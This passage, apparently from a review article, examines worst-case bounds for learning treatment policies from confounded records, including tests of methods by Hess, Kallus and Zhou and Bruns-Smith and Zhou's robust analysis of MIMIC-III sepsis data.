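| 4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

The standard method did best under weak confounding, where caution reduced performance, but the new method had a clear advantage when confounding was stronger. When Hess and colleagues fixed the true Λ at 7 and varied the assumed value from 1 to 100, their method always beat the standard one, while Kallus and Zhou's returned to its baseline as the assumed Λ grew.

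A second test, on data adapted from a trial of home visits to infants, casts doubt on Hess and colleagues' view that excess caution explains the weak results of Kallus and Zhou's method. At Λ = 1, where neither method allows for any confounding, Kallus and Zhou's method improved on random treatment by only 0.02, against 2.42 for the new method and 2.19 for the standard one. Caution cannot explain this failure, so the cause must lie in the estimation or the optimisation. The new method's improvement rose to 3.05 at Λ = 1.6, which suggests some benefit from allowing for confounding.

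The third test used a randomised trial of aspirin and heparin for stroke. Hess and colleagues deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average pressure, then removed the blood pressure column. Their method gave the longest survival and did best at Λ = 24. If the trial's four treatment groups were equally large and half of the patients had high blood pressure, these deletions would change the odds of an action by a factor of only about 2. The best-performing Λ was therefore far above the true one, so part of the gain may have come from something other than an accurate worst case.

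Two of Hess and colleagues' theoretical claims go too far. The first is that, with enough data, minimising their bound (their outcomes are losses) also optimises the policy's true value. The clinic is a counterexample, because the policy with the best worst case has a recovery rate of 0.5 when 0.6 is possible. The second is that maximising the worst-case value is equivalent to minimising the worst-case loss against a baseline. This is true only of their bound on that loss, which combines the worst case for the new policy with the best case for the baseline, each calculated separately. The baseline adds the same constant for every policy, so it cannot affect the choice. But in the clinic at Λ = 4, such a bound would put the worst-case loss of "treat everybody" against itself at 0.80 − 0.425 = 0.375, when the true loss is zero.

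### Objections to planning for the worst case

The most common objection is that these rules prevent beneficial changes. If the file came from the coin-toss clinic, keeping the clinicians in charge would mean 13 fewer recoveries per 100 patients. Kallus and Zhou found the same problem in their own experiment. When the treatment was good for almost everyone, returning to the baseline was worse than ignoring confounding.

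They defend the asymmetry by arguing that in medicine, a policy that might do more harm than the standard of care is unacceptable. This is persuasive if good evidence supports the standard of care, but less so if that standard is only a habit. They also offer a less cautious version for cases where hidden information affected only exceptional patients. It limits how far the weights may move on average, as well as for each patient. The analyst must then choose a second number that the data cannot confirm.

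Sharper bounds can reduce excess caution, but not in the clinic, where the bounds are already sharp.

Another objection is that each rule handles untested actions badly. Suppose the clinic could also use a new drug that is not in its records, so its recovery rate could be anything from 0 to 1. The rule that maximises the worst-case value would never use the drug, however promising it was. The rule that minimises worst-case regret has the opposite fault. It would give the drug to about 42% of patients if the only alternative were treating everybody as before, simply because nothing is known about the drug.

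The recommendation can also depend on the chosen Λ. In the clinic, minimising regret means treating everybody at any Λ below 1.81, 91% of patients at Λ = 2, 72% at Λ = 4 and 63% with no limit on Λ. An analyst can report the whole range, but a clinic still has to act on one Λ. Maximising the worst-case value avoids this problem here only because it means treating everybody at every Λ, which is the wrong choice.

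Finally, worst-case rules do not use judgements about which worlds are likely. An analyst who gave the hidden-severity clinic a probability of 80% and the coin-toss clinic 20% would expect a recovery rate of 0.54 from treating everybody and 0.56 from treating nobody, and would correctly choose to treat nobody. Defenders of worst-case rules can reply that the file contains no information about these probabilities, so another analyst could give each clinic 50% and choose to treat everybody.

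### Using the bounds to guide experiments

If the clinic can experiment, it does not have to decide from old records alone. For instance, it could treat a randomly chosen 72% of patients and would soon learn both recovery rates. It can use the bounds to shorten the experiment.

An online learner usually chooses the action with the highest upper confidence bound, which makes it explore. *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* (2025), which studies data without confounding, notes that a learner guided by lower bounds has no built-in exploration and depends entirely on the quality of its old data.

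Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim combined confidence bounds with causal bounds in work from 2017 and 2019, which Bareinboim and colleagues restate. If the learner's upper confidence bound for an action lies outside the causal interval from the old records, the learner uses the nearest end of the interval instead. In their example, the better action succeeds 40% of the time and the worse one 10%, but the confounded records show rates of 0% and 12.5%. With no limit on the confounder, the causal bounds are 0% to 80% for the better action and 10% to 30% for the worse one.

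These intervals overlap, so an offline analyst could not choose between the actions. An online learner can, because it can try the better action and learn that this action succeeds 40% of the time, above the worse action's upper bound of 30%. Over 10,000 rounds, the theoretical limit on total reward lost through wrong choices falls from about 247 to 1.3. In the simulation, the learner with causal bounds settled on the better action almost at once.

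The bounds do not always help. In a second version of the example, the worse action succeeds 30% of the time, but its upper bound is 0.5. This is above the better action's success rate of 0.4, and the learner that used the bounds did no better or worse than one that started from scratch. In both versions, a learner that treated the old records as its own experiments did worst. The hidden-severity clinic resembles the second version, because the upper bound for treatment at Λ = 4 is 0.80, which is above the best achievable rate of 0.6.

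*Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) adds two refinements. Before the experiment starts, its algorithm discards every action whose upper bound is below another action's lower bound. It also uses the bounds to cap the variance it allows for in each action's reward. If an action succeeds at most 10% of the time, for example, the variance of its reward is at most 0.09 instead of 0.25, so the algorithm needs fewer trials to evaluate it.

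Bruns-Smith and Zhou extend the idea to sequences of decisions by capping the learner's optimistic action values with robust upper bounds. Their method again requires a memoryless confounder. They compared three learners on a simulated problem with four decisions, a true Λ of 3 and 250 online trajectories, averaging over 200 runs. The learner with robust bounds had less than half the total regret of one that started from scratch. The learner that ignored the confounding had more than 10 times the regret of the one that started from scratch, because the old data made it strongly favor the wrong action, which took many trials to correct.

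Bruns-Smith and Zhou call these experiments preliminary, and they gave the robust learner the correct Λ. If Λ is too small, the learner could permanently miss a better policy. In the clinic, any Λ below about 1.38 puts the upper bound for treating nobody under 0.5, the recovery rate the learner would observe when it treats patients. It would then keep treating everybody and never find out that treating nobody is better. The learner could still detect the error, because at Λ = 1.38 the lower bound for treatment is 0.62, but only half of the treated patients would recover. To do so, it has to compare its results with the bounds, and it has to discard the bounds when the two conflict.

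## Worst-case values on intensive-care records

Researchers can run a learned policy in a simulator to see how well it does, but with hospital records they have to evaluate it using the same data that may have biased it. This problem has been studied most closely for sepsis. Bruns-Smith and Zhou applied robust fitted Q-iteration to sepsis records from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital.

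### The AI Clinician and its critics

Doctors treat low blood pressure from sepsis with intravenous fluids and, if those are not enough, vasopressors. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that more than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital and that the right balance between the two treatments is still debated. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a proof-of-concept system that learned doses of both from past records. According to *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, the system recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave, and survival was highest among patients whose actual doses were closest to its recommendations. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* describes a similar system by Raghu and colleagues, which was evaluated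 in the same way with a similar result.

This pattern is weak evidence for a policy, because it can appear even if the dose has no effect on mortality. Suppose doctors give low doses to mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die, and high doses to severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. A program that recommends the low dose for everyone matches the doctors' choice only for the mildly ill. Mortality is then 5% where the doses match and 40% where they differ, even though the program uses no information about the effects of treatment.

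In 2019 Omer Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care, in which they warned that clinicians may have had reasons for treatment that the data do not contain. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Aldo Faisal and Leo Anthony Celi, co-wrote both the guidelines and an earlier preprint, *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018).

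The problem was still open several years later. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, write that learned sepsis policies face a "severe evaluation challenge". They propose a new off-policy evaluation method and a reward that accounts for the main causes of death and the indicators in treatment guidelines. A better reward makes the goal clearer, but it does not explain why a doctor chose a particular dose.

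There is more prospective evidence for programs that detect sepsis. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, another review, describes a study of an alert system across more than 590,000 patient encounters. Mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. This comparison could still be confounded, because the clinicians decided which alerts to act on. The review also reports that, in independent tests, a widely used rival system caught only 33% of sepsis cases and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Sepsis detection can be tested this way because the records eventually show who had sepsis, but they don't show how a patient would have fared on a different dose.

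### What happened to the values at Λ = 2

The 2023 version of the case study covers the 72 hours after the onset of sepsis. Bruns-Smith and Zhou divided the doses of fluid and vasopressor into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. The recorded state includes age, weight, blood pressure, heart rate, blood counts and oxygen levels. The reward is −1 if the patient dies, +1 if the patient leaves the hospital and 0 otherwise. The policies plan up to 11 decisions ahead. Decision-tree models estimate the clinicians' action probabilities, the thresholds and the values.

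They learned one policy with ordinary fitted Q-iteration and another that maximises the worst-case value at Λ = 2. The table shows the estimates over the patients' starting states.

| Policy | Λ used to evaluate it | Average value | Value at the 10th percentile | Starting states at or below −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | Strongly positive | Strongly positive | Not reported |
| Robust | 2 | Above 0 | Strongly negative | Nearly 1,000 |
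| Ordinary | 2 | Slightly below 0 | −1 or lower | About 1,600 |

A hidden variable that changes the odds of each action by at most a factor of two could therefore explain all of the ordinary policy's apparent benefit. At Λ = 3, even the robust policy's values are mostly negative. Bruns-Smith and Zhou conclude that evaluations based on these records are highly sensitive to unrecorded variables.

The large number of actions helps explain this sensitivity. If clinicians chose each of the 25 actions equally often, or 4% of the time, the worst case at Λ = 2 could raise a small recorded risk of death by a factor of 1.96, compared with 1.5 for an action they chose half of the time. At each of the 11 decisions, the worst case can also raise the probability of moving to a more dangerous state by the same factor.

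The algorithm chose the robust policy to maximise the worst-case average, so that policy should score higher on it whether or not there is any confounding. The higher score is therefore not evidence that the policy would save more patients. A comparison with the clinicians' average outcome would be more useful, and that outcome can be calculated from the records without any causal assumption, but the case study does not report it. An average just above 0 is also a low standard. If every episode ended in death or discharge, it would mean that just over half of the patients survived.

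### Estimates below the lowest possible value

The last column of the table points to a problem with the estimates, because an exact worst-case value is at least −1 for any Λ. A patient can die or leave the hospital only once in an episode, so the total reward is never below −1. The worst case is a weighted average of recorded outcomes, with positive weights that average 1, so it cannot be lower than the lowest of them. The same is true at every step of the backward calculation.

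A value can be exactly −1 only if every recorded course the policy could follow from that state ends in death, because a finite Λ leaves some weight on every survivor. This seems very unlikely for 1,000 starting states, so most of the estimates in that column are probably below −1 and must contain estimation error. This is an inference from the reward coding. Bruns-Smith and Zhou cut their histograms off at −1, which they describe as representing death, and do not discuss how an estimate could be lower. At Λ = 3 they report a large group of values below −1.

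Between 6% and 10% of the robust policy's estimates appear to be at or below the floor. The 1,600 states include the whole lowest tenth, so there are at most about 16,000 starting states. The group of nearly 1,000 does not seem to cover the whole lowest tenth, which suggests there are at least about 10,000.

One possible cause is an error in the threshold that separates the worst outcomes from the rest. Suppose that all patients in some state die, so the correct threshold is −1, but the model estimates it as −0.8. At Λ = 2, for an action with a share of 4%, the corrected target is

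0.52 × (−1) + 0.48 × [ −0.8 + 3 × (−0.2) ] = −1.19

The backward calculation then passes this value to earlier decisions, where further errors can lower it again. These errors make the bound too low, so on their own they would leave it valid.

The regressions that estimate the values can err in either direction, though. If some estimates are visibly too low, others may be too high by similar amounts, and checking them against a floor would not reveal this. Choosing the highest of 25 uncertain estimates also favours overestimates, as in ordinary offline learning. The case study gives no confidence intervals for the values, so readers cannot tell how large these errors are.

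A simple remedy would be to raise any estimate below −1 to −1 at every step, much as pessimistic value iteration cuts its values off at the lowest possible return. Valid bounds would remain valid. The result for the ordinary policy, whose worst-case average was only slightly negative, might change if that average includes impossible values from more than a tenth of the starting states.

### The robust policy is not always gentler

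In the 2023 version, planning for the worst case only partly made treatment milder. The ordinary policy gave most patients either nothing or the lowest dose of fluid. As Λ rose, the number of untreated patients increased sharply and the number who received only fluid fell, but the number who received both fluid and vasopressors was more than ten times as high at Λ = 2.5 as at Λ = 1.

This may happen partly because the reward counts only deaths and discharges, so it penalises an aggressive treatment only if the treatment affects one of them. The bound also lowers an action's value less if clinicians often chose it for similar patients. Clinicians may often withhold treatment from stable patients and use both treatments for patients in shock, so the robust policy could move towards both extremes. Bruns-Smith and Zhou do not test this explanation.

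The pattern also changed in a later revision, where Bruns-Smith and Zhou added measurements and treatments from earlier steps to the state and extended the horizon to 15 decisions. In the revised analysis, fewer patients receive little or no treatment as Λ rises, fewer receive only fluid, and vasopressor use increases.

The cause of the reversal is hard to identify because several things changed together. The group that used to contain untreated patients now also contains those on low doses of both treatments. The policy at Λ = 1 also changed, from mostly little or no treatment to an even mix of treatments. Modelling choices unrelated to hidden confounding can therefore change the recommended treatment as much as Λ does.

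Bruns-Smith and Zhou point out that the new pattern agrees with clinical studies that favour vasopressors over large volumes of fluid. The AI Clinician also recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but when a different algorithm was applied to records from Bern, its delphic penalty led to less of both treatments for severely ill patients. Bruns-Smith and Zhou say their case study is not meant as a medical analysis.

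### Testing whether the confounder has memory

The bounds assume that, once the recorded state is known, the hidden confounder does not depend on the past. A passing episode of distress might meet this condition. Frailty would meet it only if the state included regular assessments of how well the patient functions. The revision gives socio-economic status as an example of a confounder that probably fails the condition, because it persists and medical records describe it poorly.

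Bruns-Smith and Zhou tested the assumption by adding earlier steps one at a time and measuring how much each improved the prediction of the next state. The first earlier step clearly improved it at 13 of the 17 time points tested, and the second at 8 of 16. The third and fourth did not clearly improve it, so they included two earlier steps in the state. The 2023 version had included none, so its bounds probably relied on an assumption that the data contradict.

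The revision also proves that passing a complete test would be enough if the hidden variable influences every action, all actions and transitions are possible, and different influences do not happen to cancel out. A complete test checks whether earlier steps help to predict both the next state and the clinicians' next action, but the case study tests only the next state. This omission matters because a doctor who keeps acting on the same unrecorded impression would leave traces mainly in the actions.

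The test can also miss a confounder if each earlier step reveals only a little about it, even when many steps together reveal much more. Bruns-Smith and Zhou calculate that a third earlier step could reduce the prediction error by at most 2.4%. In the example from Namkoong and colleagues, a coin toss fixes the return and the decision-maker slightly favours one action. Each of the first few earlier actions reduces the squared error in predicting the return by just under 3%, yet after 20 decisions, a policy that is no better than any other appears almost perfect. A slightly weaker confounder of the same kind would stay within the 2.4% limit. The comparison is rough, because a patient's state has many dimensions and the coin example has only one outcome.

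Each added step makes it harder to find records that match both the patient's history and the target policy's actions, and in the worst case the effective amount of data shrinks exponentially. If a confounder lasts for the whole stay, Bruns-Smith and Zhou advise against using their bounds and recommend collecting better measurements or using methods for partially observable problems.

### Which Λ is realistic in intensive care?

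The revision calibrates Λ by leaving out each recorded feature in turn. The 90th percentile of the changes in the odds corresponds to Λ = 1.42, and the 99th to Λ = 2.48. In the 2023 version, the ordinary policy's worst-case average was negative at Λ = 2, so a hidden variable no stronger than the most influential recorded features could remove the apparent benefit. This comparison is only approximate because the two versions use different states.

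The calibration is also hard to interpret. A program produces its features by compressing the original measurements, so a doctor cannot say whether an unrecorded impression matters more than "feature 12". Including earlier steps in the state makes interpretation harder still, because dropping today's value of a feature while keeping yesterday's may hardly change the odds, even if the feature strongly influences treatment.

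### How to check a bound against real outcomes

No analysis of MIMIC-III alone can show whether these bounds contain the true values. A randomised trial could, by assigning some patients to the learned policy and others to usual care. It would need about 2,600 patients in each group to detect a fall in mortality from 20% to 17% with the usual error rates, and the policy would have to be safe enough to try.

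Trials of simpler policies could provide an earlier test. If a trial compared starting vasopressors early with giving more fluid first, an analyst could compute bounds for both rules from old records and check whether the trial's results fell inside them. Results outside the bounds would mean that Λ was too small, the confounder had memory, the estimates were poor or the trial's patients were different. A match would not confirm the assumptions, because the bounds might contain the results only by being wide.

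Researchers can run another check without treating anybody, by deleting a recorded variable that influenced the doctors. Pace and colleagues did this to test the delphic penalty. For a causal bound, the analyst would proceed as follows:

1. Use the complete records to calculate how much the variable changes the odds of each action, which gives the correct Λ for that variable.
2. Delete the variable, together with any close substitutes, and compute the bounds at this Λ.
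3. Restore the variable, estimate the policy's value again and see whether it lies within the bounds.

Deleting a chronic illness from the records would test what happens when the confounder persists, and deleting a brief change in blood pressure would come closer to testing the memoryless case. Neither version of the case study reports such a test. The results would still be inconclusive, because even with the deleted variable restored, the records lack whatever the doctors never wrote down.

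Hospitals could reduce that uncertainty by recording more of doctors' reasons for the doses they choose. A program could run in the background without influencing treatment, and prompt a doctor for a reason whenever the chosen dose was very different from the one it would have recommended. The answers would turn some hidden confounders into recorded variables and help analysts judge whether a Λ of 2 was too low for the decisions in the older records.
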